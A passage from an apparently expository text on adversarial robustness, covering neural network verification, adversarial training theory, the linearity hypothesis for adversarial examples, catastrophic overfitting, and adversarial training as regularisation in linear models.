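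For the triangle network, the verifier has to prove that the output stays below 2.5, but its first bound is 3. Suppose it splits on whether x₁ or x₂ is larger, then on whether x₂ or x₃ is. If x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃, the first two edges contribute (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₃) = x₁ − x₃, which is at most 1. The third edge adds at most 1, so the output is at most 2, which is enough for this case. Some of the other cases need a third split. The splits produce six cases, one for each order of the three inputs, and a bound of 2 in every case proves the classifier is robust.

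Here branch and bound saves no work over checking every activation region, since there are also six regions. It helps when a bound settles a case in which many units can still switch, because the verifier can then skip the combinations of their states. If the threshold were 3.5 instead of 2.5, the first bound would settle the problem without any splits.

Developers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen and colleagues report on the 2025 edition, in which seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. Whoever proposed a set chose the time limit for each problem, and the limits for one set could add up to at most six hours. The sets included:

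| Task | Network parameters | Input numbers | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, with transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |

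The largest network had 138 million parameters, but in some of its problems the attacker could change only one pixel. The kind of network also matters a lot. The two transformers, which their designers kept small to make verification feasible, classify only about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly. Their perturbations have size 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems on the main track, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by finding an adversarial example or other violation. The next two tools, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, solved 2,437 and 2,092. The scoring compares each tool with the best one on each set, so a problem that no tool solved doesn't lower any tool's score. α,β-CROWN's 1,566.9 points out of 1,600 therefore don't mean that it solved 98% of the problems. The results are also weak evidence about typical images. For the CIFAR-100 set, for example, the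 designers removed the images that a basic linear bound could already certify.

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the strongest verifiers have converged on branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. One set of problems tests the verifiers on 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as ReLU networks like those in the hardness proofs. The aircraft networks are the ones Katz and colleagues first verified in 2017, when some problems took days and others never finished.

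Rounding causes problems even for complete verifiers. The VNN-COMP organisers found inputs that broke the required property on one kind of hardware but not on another. So they published two sets of results, one of which allowed an error of one millionth when checking such inputs.

### Training on an approximate worst case

Danskin's theorem, which gives the training gradient when a single perturbation is worst, also covers ties. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss in the ball. If the weights move slightly in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

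max over worst-case δ of h·∇L(θ, x + δ)

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the weights.

In the earlier example of a tie, where the two gradients were (2, 1) and (−2, 1), φ therefore rises both along (2, 1) and in the opposite direction. Mądry and colleagues argued that moving against the gradient at any worst-case input lowers φ, but their proof establishes only that φ rises along the gradient. If φ were smooth, it would then have to fall in the opposite direction, but it has a crease wherever worst-case inputs tie.

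The direction of steepest descent depends on all the tied perturbations. It is opposite to the shortest weighted average of their gradients. In the example, that average is (0, 1), so only the second weight should change. Latorre et al. base their corrected method on this idea. On CIFAR-10, it made robustness rise faster than PGD training did in the early stages. When Raina and colleagues later tried the method on text classifiers, accuracy under the word-swapping attack rose from 17.8% to 56.5%. Much of this gain was again illusory, because the method rescales the gradient to a fixed length, which had made the classifiers extremely overconfident.

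Ties do less harm in a linear model, because its loss is convex in the weights for every fixed perturbation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features (2019)* states a version of Danskin's theorem for this case, in which the gradient at any worst-case input is a subgradient of the robust loss. A step against a subgradient may raise the loss, but if it is small enough, it brings the weights closer to the best ones. For example, the convex function 2|w₁| + |w₂| has its minimum at (0, 0), and both (2, 1) and (−2, 1) are subgradients at (0, 5). A step of −0.1·(2, 1) leads to (−0.2, 4.9), which raises the function from 5 to 5.3 but reduces the distance to the minimum from 5 to 4.90. With steps that shrink at a suitable rate, the weights converge to a minimum. The cycling that Balcan and colleagues found in linear models does not contradict this, because their classifier jumps to its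 best reply in every round instead of taking small steps. A deep network's loss is not convex in the weights, so a step that raises the loss might not bring them closer to a minimum.

A more common problem in deep networks is that PGD does not find a worst-case input. In the one-input example, replacing the factor 3 with a parameter a gives the margin 1 + 0.5δ − a·ReLU(δ − 0.4). Lowering a from 3 to below 2.5 would make the classifier robust. At the true worst case, δ = 1, the hidden unit outputs 0.6 and a gradient step correctly lowers a. If PGD stops at δ = −1, the unit is off, the gradient with respect to a is zero, and training does not change a. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a version of Danskin's theorem that covers networks with ReLUs, but it too requires a true worst-case perturbation.

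Mądry and colleagues argue that an approximate answer is still useful because a local peak is the worst case within some smaller region around it. The theorem therefore applies to that region, and training on the peak removes at least that weakness. They also found that the loss under PGD fell steadily during training. Even so, the loss could be higher elsewhere in the ball.

Johnson and Rim train networks without a search. They use the pattern of units that are on and off at x to compute a few directions in which the network is especially sensitive, and they train it to respond less along them. On MNIST this takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. The resulting networks were as robust as those trained with 40-step PGD when the perturbation's ℓ2 length was at most 1.2% of the image's, and as robust as those trained with 3-step PGD up to 2%. PGD training did better for larger perturbations.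 This is consistent with how the method works, since its description of the network holds only near x, where few units have switched.

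## How close to linear is a deep network around an input?

FGSM and each step of PGD treat a deep network as if it were linear near the input. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this works because networks are close to linear, and that their near-linearity also makes them vulnerable. Designers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear functions are easy to train. Even in sigmoid networks, whose units flatten out for large inputs, designers tune the weights to keep most units in their nearly linear range. If a network is close to linear, many tiny changes to its input can add up to a large change in its score, as they do in a linear classifier.

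Their main evidence was that FGSM, an attack derived for linear models, also fools deep ones. They tested maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of inputs, on a scale where pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

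Two maxout networks trained on MNIST images with random noise served as controls. One was trained with either +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and it misclassified 86.2% of FGSM inputs. The other was trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε, and it misclassified 90.4%. A network trained on FGSM inputs misclassified only 17.9%. Training on random noise gives little protection because the noise's effects on a nearly linear score mostly cancel.

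The hypothesis would also explain why an input that fools one network often fools another. If both networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, their gradients should point in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues took inputs designed to fool a maxout network and looked at those that a linear classifier also got wrong. The two models predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When they replaced the linear classifier with an RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, the agreement was 54.3%.

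These results support the claim that a linear step often finds some adversarial input. The claim that the linear model gives the worst input in the ball is much stronger, because an attack succeeds whenever the score ends up on the wrong side of the boundary, even if the score changed nonlinearly along the way and another input would have pushed it further past the boundary.

### Networks with random weights

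The clearest theoretical support comes from networks that nobody has trained. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the score

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aᵢψ(wᵢ·x)

where the sum runs over k hidden units and ψ is the activation function, such as the ReLU. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. With d input numbers, every weight in wᵢ is Gaussian with variance 1/d, and x has Euclidean length √d. They proved that a single gradient step of roughly length 1 changes the sign of f(x) with high probability.

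The proof uses the size of the score, the size of the gradient and how quickly the gradient changes. The terms of the sum have random signs and largely cancel, so for ReLU units the score is typically about 0.71 in size, whatever k and d are. The gradient with respect to the input also has a length of about 0.71. If the network were exactly linear, a step of length about 0.71/0.71 = 1 would bring the score to zero. An input with as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 photograph has length √3072, or about 55, so this step is less than 2% of the input's length.

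The gradient also barely changes over such a short step. The sum wᵢ·x that reaches a hidden unit is typically about 1 in size, and a step of length 1 in a direction chosen independently of the weights changes it by about 1/√d, or 0.018 here. Only units whose sum was already that close to zero can switch on or off. About 0.6% of units switch, which changes the gradient by roughly 11% of its length. The gradient's direction does depend on the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues prove a bound that covers all directions at once.

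In a network with a million hidden units, 0.6% is about 6,000 units, so the step crosses thousands of activation regions. The function still stays close to linear because each unit contributes very little to the gradient.

For ReLU networks, the theorem requires the number of hidden units to be somewhat larger than the input dimension d, but smaller than a number that grows almost exponentially with a power of d. Bubeck and colleagues also ran experiments on networks with up to six hidden layers. In large enough networks, a gradient step changed the sign of the output for every input they tried, and the length of the step stayed roughly constant as d grew.

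Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the theorem to any fixed number of layers, provided that the narrowest layer is not too small compared with the widest. The step is again about √d times shorter than the input, but the constant factor grows exponentially with depth. They also proved that sufficiently deep random networks can compute a nearly constant function, whose output barely changes with the input, so the theorem needs some limit on depth.

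*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader range of activation functions. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient. This is enough to show that a gradient step finds an adversarial input, but not to rule out that a step in some other direction would change the output more. The two earlier proofs show that the gradient is almost constant throughout a ball around x, so within that ball the gradient step is also close to the worst ℓ2 perturbation.

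All three theorems are about untrained networks. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

### Measurements on trained networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the hypothesis with their method for following a ReLU network along a line. They drew a line from each test image to an FGSM input that changed its label, and counted the straight pieces of the network's output along it. If the hypothesis required both ends to lie in the same activation region, there would be only one piece, but they found many. In one set of results for ordinarily trained networks, the median FGSM line had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction, although the ratio was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the images.

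They concluded that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. But they acknowledged that the assumption is stronger than necessary, since neighbouring pieces may have almost the same slope, as in the random networks above. They therefore also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line, and found an average relative error of more than 250%.

This is better evidence of nonlinearity, but a gradient can change a lot without changing the attack's effect on the score. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) at the image and (1, 2.5) everywhere else along a step in the first direction. The relative error in the gradient is 250%, yet the score changes by exactly the amount predicted from the gradient at the image. Judging a linear attack therefore also requires comparing the actual change in the score with the predicted change.

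Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, tested seven trained image encoders, which are networks that turn a photograph into a list of features. They moved each image in a fixed direction and recorded how far they could move it before the change in the features differed from the linear prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. They measured distance in grey levels, where one grey level is a typical change of 1 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

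In random directions, the features departed from the linear prediction at a median distance of 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. Rounding an image to whole brightness values causes an error of about 0.29 grey levels. The usual attack limit of 8 grey levels is at least 25 times the median distance. The linear prediction failed at even smaller distances in the encoder's most sensitive direction. At about one grey level in that direction, the features had moved less than a fifth as far as predicted.

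Training had shortened the range over which the prediction held, by very different amounts:

| Encoder | Median departure before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 grey levels | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 13.2 | 0.12 |
| ViT-S/16 | 6.9 | 0.16 |

So for two of these three networks, near-linearity at the start of training is a poor predictor of how linear the trained network is. But *Neural Expansion* (2026) found that training lengthened the linear range in most input directions for small fully connected networks on MNIST. Before training, the linear prediction held out to a distance of 0.2 to 0.4 in every direction. After training, it held out to about 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and 1.2 in the least sensitive. The test checked only whether the output moved in the predicted direction, not how far it moved.

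Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested two published methods that rely on the linear prediction. One of them, ODIN, detects images unlike those a classifier was trained on. It takes a step of 0.357 grey levels along the sign of a gradient, much as FGSM does. The step changed ODIN's confidence score in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but the typical change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size.

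The other method, the DeepFool attack, repeatedly treats the classifier as linear, calculates the distance to the nearest boundary, and moves 2% farther than that. If the classifier were linear, the first step would always change the label. Across four classifiers, it did so for 8.5% to 39.4% of images. Most of the failures were near misses, since the gap between the two scores had typically changed by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, and a few more steps usually changed the label.

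DeepFool's first steps were typically only 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels. The boundaries of these ordinary classifiers are so close to the images that a linear step covers most of the distance before the linear prediction becomes badly wrong. This helps explain why linear attacks find adversarial inputs so easily, but it doesn't support the claim about worst-case inputs at ε = 8/255, which is 8 grey levels. In four encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues followed along random directions, the rate at which the features changed was almost unrelated to its starting value after 1.0 to 2.7 grey levels.

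### Boundary tilting

Even an exactly linear model need not be vulnerable to small changes in its input. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that Goodfellow and colleagues had compared a perturbation's effect with its size but not with the score it must overcome to change the model's classification. As the number of input dimensions increases, that score can grow as fast as the effect.

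They tested this by enlarging the images in the 3-versus-7 problem from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of inputs per image by 51. They added a little noise and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both models had an error rate of 2.7% on unaltered images. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, they needed perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases.

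They also built a problem in which no small perturbation changes a linear classifier's decision. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly, so an attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary. A person would also place the resulting image between the two classes.

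Tanay and Griffin disagreed with Goodfellow and colleagues about what the worst perturbation looks like on real MNIST digits. They saw a clear resemblance between a linear model's weights and the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbations were also easy to see, whereas deep networks can fail on changes that look like faint noise. Successful attacks on linear models on MNIST are therefore weak evidence about why deep networks fail.

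Their own explanation is that a boundary can separate the data well and still pass very close to it. Suppose the first input number is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. A classifier with weights (cos θ, sin θ) and no constant gets every example right for any angle θ below 90°, because the second weight is always multiplied by 0. But the ℓ2 flipping distance is cos θ, which falls from 1 at θ = 0° to 0.16 at θ = 81°. The attacker gains by changing the second number.

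Real data usually vary at least a little in every direction. Tanay and Griffin worked out a case with Gaussian data that have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. They measure a boundary's tilt from the boundary of the classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest average. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but it shortens the typical distance from an example to the boundary by a factor of about six. They also found that linear models tilt further when weak regularisation lets them overfit.

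*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training removes this kind of tilt from deep networks, which would explain why the loss gradients of robust networks look more like meaningful images.

Boundary tilting is compatible with using linear steps to attack networks. It shows that small changes to the input of a nearly linear network become dangerous only when the slope is steep relative to the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the linear calculation the "cleanest explanation" of why adversarial examples are more than numerical accidents, but the calculation does not explain why training produces the weights it assumes.

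### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM is the clearest case in which one of the two claims about linear steps holds and the other fails. FGSM's single step takes much less computation than PGD's many steps, but training with it often works for a while and then fails suddenly. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter described this failure in 2020, and it became known as catastrophic overfitting. The network continues to resist FGSM, but its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, often within a single pass through the training data.

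A simple example shows how both can be true. Let t be the fraction of the full FGSM step that the attacker takes, and let the margin along that line be

m(t) = 1 − 4t + 8·ReLU(t − 0.5)

At t = 0 the slope is −4, so the linear model predicts a margin of −3 at the end of the step. The margin falls to −1 at t = 0.5, but then a hidden unit switches on and the margin rises back to 1 at t = 1. FGSM takes the full step to t = 1 and finds no error, although half a step would have caused one. Training on FGSM inputs rewards a high margin at t = 1, regardless of the margin at t = 0.5.

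*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a real network that had collapsed while training with ε = 8/255. When the researchers varied the size of the FGSM step, accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. When they stepped in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network has learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes but not the sizes in between.

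Pan (2026) followed the collapse in much finer detail in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. In one run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the data. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they match and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

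The training loss barely reflected the collapse in robustness. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of weights from earlier in training, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore does little to steer gradient descent back toward the robust weights. A weak attack can also be misleading, since accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse.

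This collapse cannot happen to a linear binary classifier, because FGSM finds the exact worst-case input for it. Given the collapse, a stronger attack might have found many more errors in Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM-trained network than the 17.9% they reported.

### Making networks locally linear

Several training methods try to prevent the collapse by keeping the loss close to linear around each example. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x. The linearity error of a perturbation δ is

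|L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

Suppose this error is at most γ everywhere in an ℓ∞ ball. The linear part of the loss rises by at most ε‖g‖₁, and FGSM achieves that rise, so

L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ ≤ loss at the FGSM input ≤ worst loss ≤ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ

FGSM then comes within 2γ of the worst loss, so the stronger claim about linear steps is approximately true for a network with a small γ. If L(x) and ε‖g‖₁ are also small enough, the network is robust.

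Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, tracked this error during training. It stayed negligible for TRADES, a method that uses many attack steps and penalises differences between the network's outputs on altered and unaltered images. In FGSM training, it jumped at the moment of collapse. Their own method, SEAT, adds the linearity error to the training loss. An earlier method, GradAlign, rewards gradients that point the same way at different places in the ball. Li and Yu compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255:

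| Training method | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps and 10 restarts | AutoAttack | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| FGSM from a random start | 78.0% | 50.8% | 45.1% | 41.5% | 1.3 |
| GradAlign | 79.5% | 52.9% | 46.8% | 44.1% | 3.3 |
| SEAT | 79.4% | 55.4% | 49.6% | 44.3% | 1.5 |
| 7-step PGD | 78.0% | 50.1% | 43.9% | 43.4% | 5.4 |
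| TRADES | 81.0% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 13.2 |

Both methods that enforce local linearity avoided the collapse and matched 7-step PGD training with less computation. SEAT's lead over PGD training was 5.7 percentage points under PGD but only 0.9 under AutoAttack, so much of it depended on the choice of attack. SEAT penalises the linearity error only at the perturbation that its one-step attack finds. The error could be larger elsewhere in the ball, and the inequality above guarantees nothing without a bound on γ over the whole ball.

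Starting FGSM from a random point also worked here without any explicit penalty, but such fixes can fail on other datasets. Teymourian and colleagues trained on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, with settings that work on standard datasets. N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before the FGSM step, kept only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. SORA, which takes shorter steps where the gradient changes quickly, kept 35.5%. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always took the longest step available, which suggests that the loss there was already close enough to linear. ELLE, another method that penalises nonlinearity, remained robust on the medical images but needed much more computation or memory.

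Pan's method keeps the attack at one step. It penalises differences between the outputs on altered and unaltered images, and when PGD accuracy on held-out images drops too far, which signals collapse, it resets the weights to their running average. None of its four runs on CIFAR-10 had a lasting collapse, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%.

Goodfellow and colleagues had expected more nonlinear models to be more resistant, yet these methods gain robustness by making the loss more linear. Distinguishing slope from curvature makes the two views easier to reconcile. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear classifier cannot be flat around every training example and still give different examples different labels. A deep network can be flat near the examples and change steeply between them, which makes it very nonlinear overall but nearly linear inside each ball.

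Measurements of robust networks fit this picture, although they seem to disagree at first. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer straight pieces around images in robustly trained networks than in ordinary ones, but Szymkowiak and colleagues found that adversarial training hardly extended the range over which the linear prediction held. For a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes, the median departure stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels, while the predicted response to a small random perturbation was about 40 times smaller at the largest attack size than at the smallest.

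The test divides the error by the predicted change, so a network can fail it even when its output hardly changes. The bound on the worst loss depends on the absolute error. If the predicted change ε‖g‖₁ is 2 and the error γ is 1, the loss can rise by up to 3. If training reduces them to 0.05 and 0.1, the ratio of error to predicted change rises from 0.5 to 2, but the loss can rise by at most 0.15.

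## What does adversarial training do to a linear model?

Because the worst-case input to a linear model has a closed form, adversarial training amounts to minimising an ordinary loss that contains the norm of the weights. This resembles regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights so that a model fits noise less closely. The two are similar in regression but can differ a great deal in classification, where the weights that training finds may depend on the algorithm as well as on the loss.

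### A penalty that fades

Let m = y(w·x + b) be the ordinary margin of an example. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the robust logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁)). An ℓ1 penalty gives log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁ instead. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the norm is inside the loss in the first formula and outside it in the second.

The position of the norm in each formula matters because it affects how strongly the norm is pushed down. The slope of the robust loss with respect to ‖w‖₁ is εs, where s = 1/(1 + exp(m − ε‖w‖₁)). The factor s is near 1 for an example that the attacker can easily push to the wrong side, and near 0 for one with a large robust margin. For the earlier classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.2, the slope is 0.085, and it falls to 0.009 if all the weights are ten times as large. An ordinary penalty with λ = 0.2 has a slope of 0.2 in both cases.

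The same factor s multiplies the data's pull on the weights, so that pull and the penalty shrink together. Suppose a model has one weight, no constant and one example, x = 1 with label +1. With an ordinary penalty of λ = 0.1, the weight stops growing at 2.2, where the two pulls balance. With an attacker who can shift x by up to 0.1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−0.9w)) for positive w. This keeps falling as w grows, so training keeps increasing the weight. If the attacker can shift x by up to 1.1, the loss is lowest at w = 0.

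Since the slope never exceeds ε, the robust loss is at most the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖₁. In the three-weight example, the robust loss is 0.554 and this bound is 1.013. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore describe the ordinary L1 penalty as more "worst case" than adversarial training. They add that adversarial training's penalty fades only if the model can reach large margins. If a model already fits the data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

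"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty in maxout networks trained on MNIST digits. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, and in one set-up it cut the error rate on unaltered test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. An ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its own training data. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not help. The position of the penalty explains only part of the difference. These networks also have ten classes and several layers, and an ℓ1 penalty overestimates the damage that a single perturbation can do to all the outputs at once.

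### Exact fits in regression

For squared error, the robust loss on one example is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*)². Consider a model with no constant and one training example, x = (2, 1) with true value y = 2, under an ℓ∞ attack. Many weights fit this example exactly, including (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4). The fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (1, 0), because a unit of the first weight moves the prediction twice as far as a unit of the second. For the same reason, the best weights at any radius have the form (a, 0) with a between 0 and 1. Their robust loss is

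(2 − 2a + εa)² = (2 + (ε − 2)a)²

If ε is below 2, the loss falls as a rises, and training returns the exact fit (1, 0). If ε is above 2, training returns zero. At ε = 2, every value of a between 0 and 1 gives the same loss. This is also the smallest radius at which the attacker can turn the input into (0, 0), for which the model predicts zero whatever its weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a general version. It applies when the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples and guarantees that an exact fit exists. Choose one number αᵢ for each of the n examples so that Σ αᵢyᵢ is as large as possible while the vector Σ αᵢxᵢ has norm at most 1 in the attacker's norm. The exact fit with the smallest dual norm minimises the robust loss if and only if

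ε ≤ 1 / (n · max |αᵢ|)

In the example, α can be at most 1/2, because the largest number in (2, 1) is 2. The threshold is therefore 1/(1/2) = 2.

The numbers αᵢ measure how much fitting each label exactly adds to the norm of the weights. If the model misses yᵢ by a small amount r, that norm can fall by at most |αᵢ|r. Let N be the smallest norm of any weights that fit the data exactly. The error adds about 2εN·r/n to the average robust loss, and the smaller norm reduces the loss by up to 2εN·ε|αᵢ|r. The error therefore doesn't lower the loss overall as long as ε|αᵢ| is at most 1/n, which the theorem requires for every example. Because the loss is convex, it is enough to check small errors.

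Ordinary squared error behaves differently because a small miss r costs only r², which is negligible next to a saving proportional to r. Any penalty, however weak, therefore pulls the model away from an exact fit. The two standard methods are the lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average squared error, and ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂². For the single example, the solutions are:

| Method | Solution | When it fits exactly | When it is zero |
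|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | (1, 0), then zero | ε up to 2 | ε from 2 |
| Lasso | (1 − λ/8, 0), then zero | only as λ approaches 0 | λ from 8 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | (0.8, 0.4), then zero | ε up to 2.24 | ε from 2.24 |
| Ridge regression | (4, 2)/(5 + λ) | only as λ approaches 0 | never |

Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same difference in simulated data with 60 examples and 200 inputs. As they lowered the radius, the training error of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold, while the errors of lasso and ridge regression approached zero gradually.

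The norm used in training should match the attack. The smallest-ℓ2 fit (0.8, 0.4) has an ℓ1 norm of 1.2, so an ℓ∞ attacker can shift its prediction by 1.2ε, but can shift the prediction of (1, 0) by only ε. This gap can grow with the square root of the number of inputs.

### Between the exact fit and zero

With more than one example, there is usually a range of radii between the exact fit and zero. Take two examples, (2, 0) with true value 2 and (0, 1) with true value 1, under an ℓ∞ attack. The exact fit is (1, 1), and α = (1/2, 1), so the threshold is 1/(2·1) = 0.5. Ribeiro and colleagues also prove that zero is a solution exactly when

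ε ≥ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σ |yᵢ|

which is 4/3 here. At ε = 0.6, training returns about (1, 0.54). It still fits the first example exactly but no longer the second, which needs more weight for each unit of prediction.

In this middle range, adversarial training can be nearly the same as lasso. Suppose the true values are all positive, the inputs average zero, and the weights are small enough that every prediction falls short of its true value. The absolute errors then average ȳ, the mean of the true values, whatever the weights. Expanding the square gives

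average robust loss = average squared error + 2εȳ‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*²

For an ℓ∞ attack, ‖w‖\* is the ℓ1 norm, so any solution that meets these conditions is also a lasso solution for some λ. Using data on ten variables for 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues plotted how the lasso weights changed with the penalty and how the adversarially trained weights changed with the radius. The two sets of curves were almost indistinguishable.

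Unlike lasso's λ, the radius for adversarial training can be chosen without knowing the size of the noise in y. Lasso's usual error guarantee needs a λ proportional to that size, which is rarely known. The radius does not depend on it because multiplying every yᵢ by ten leaves the ratio in the condition for a zero solution unchanged. One can therefore generate random noise of any size, calculate the radius at which training on that noise alone would return zero, and use a radius of that order for the real data. With inputs of bounded size, this radius is proportional to √(log p / n), where p is the number of inputs. The guaranteed prediction error on the training inputs then has the same order as for lasso with a well-chosen λ.

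With many noisy examples, the recommended radius is above the exact-fit threshold. A model that fits noisy values exactly has an error equal to the noise variance, which does not shrink as n grows, so it could not satisfy the guarantee. On the wheat genomes mentioned earlier, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a model trained adversarially with a default radius explained 35% of the variation in a trait. Lasso, with λ tuned by repeated testing on held-out data, explained 38%, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

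The fast solvers described earlier make these solutions practical to compute. For classification, Ribeiro and colleagues add momentum to their solver, which improves the guaranteed error after k steps from order 1/k to order 1/k².

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) extends both thresholds to a family of methods in which the attacker may use a different radius tᵢ on each example. Ordinary adversarial training is at one end of the family and limits every tᵢ to at most ε. The square-root lasso is at the other end and limits only the root mean square of the tᵢ to ε. It minimises the root-mean-square error plus ε‖w‖₁, and was already known to work without knowing the noise level. The methods in between limit the average of tᵢᵖ for some p above 2.

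The square-root lasso also fits the data exactly below a threshold, usually a higher one. In the example with two data points, its threshold is 0.63, compared with 0.5 for every other member of the family. When p is above 2 and the fit is exact, the attacker does best by using the same radius on every example, so small errors raise the loss by as much as they do in ordinary adversarial training. With a root-mean-square limit, the attacker can use a larger radius on the examples the model misses and a smaller one on the rest, so errors raise the loss more.

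### Classification and the direction of the weights

In classification, the outcome depends on whether any weights classify every training example correctly throughout its ball. If some do, the data are robustly separable. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, study this with the exponential loss, exp(−margin), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. In a model without a constant, the average robust loss is

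exp(ε‖w‖\*) · average of exp(−y w·x)

Minimising the adversarial loss is equivalent to minimising its logarithm, which is ε‖w‖\* plus the log of the ordinary loss. If ε is too large for the data to be robustly separable, the adversarial loss grows without limit as the weights grow in any direction, so the best weights are finite. Li and colleagues prove that these weights also minimise the ordinary loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖\*. Comparing the slopes of the two objectives shows that λ equals ε times the ordinary loss at the solution.

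If the data are robustly separable, scaling up a good set of weights always lowers the loss, and no finite weights are best. Only the direction of the weights matters for the labels, and many directions allow the loss to approach zero. The algorithm picks one of them, a tendency called implicit bias. Daniel Soudry and others showed that ordinary gradient descent tends to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin. Li and colleagues proved that adversarial training by gradient descent, with small enough steps, tends to the direction of the largest robust margin:

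max over ‖w‖₂ = 1 of min over i of [yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖\*]

The formula contains two norms. The attacker's ball determines ‖w‖\*, while the ℓ2 length in the constraint comes from gradient descent.

Suppose the points (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2) are both labelled +1, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 1/4. In ordinary training, the largest-margin direction points from the origin to the nearest point on the segment joining them. That point is (1/2, 1/4), so the direction is (2, 1)/√5. When both weights are positive, the attacker lowers both coordinates of each point by 1/4, which moves the points to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). The nearest point on the new segment is (1/4, 0), so the direction becomes (1, 0).

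| Direction | Ordinary margin | Robust margin | ℓ∞ change needed to flip a label |
|---|---|---|---|
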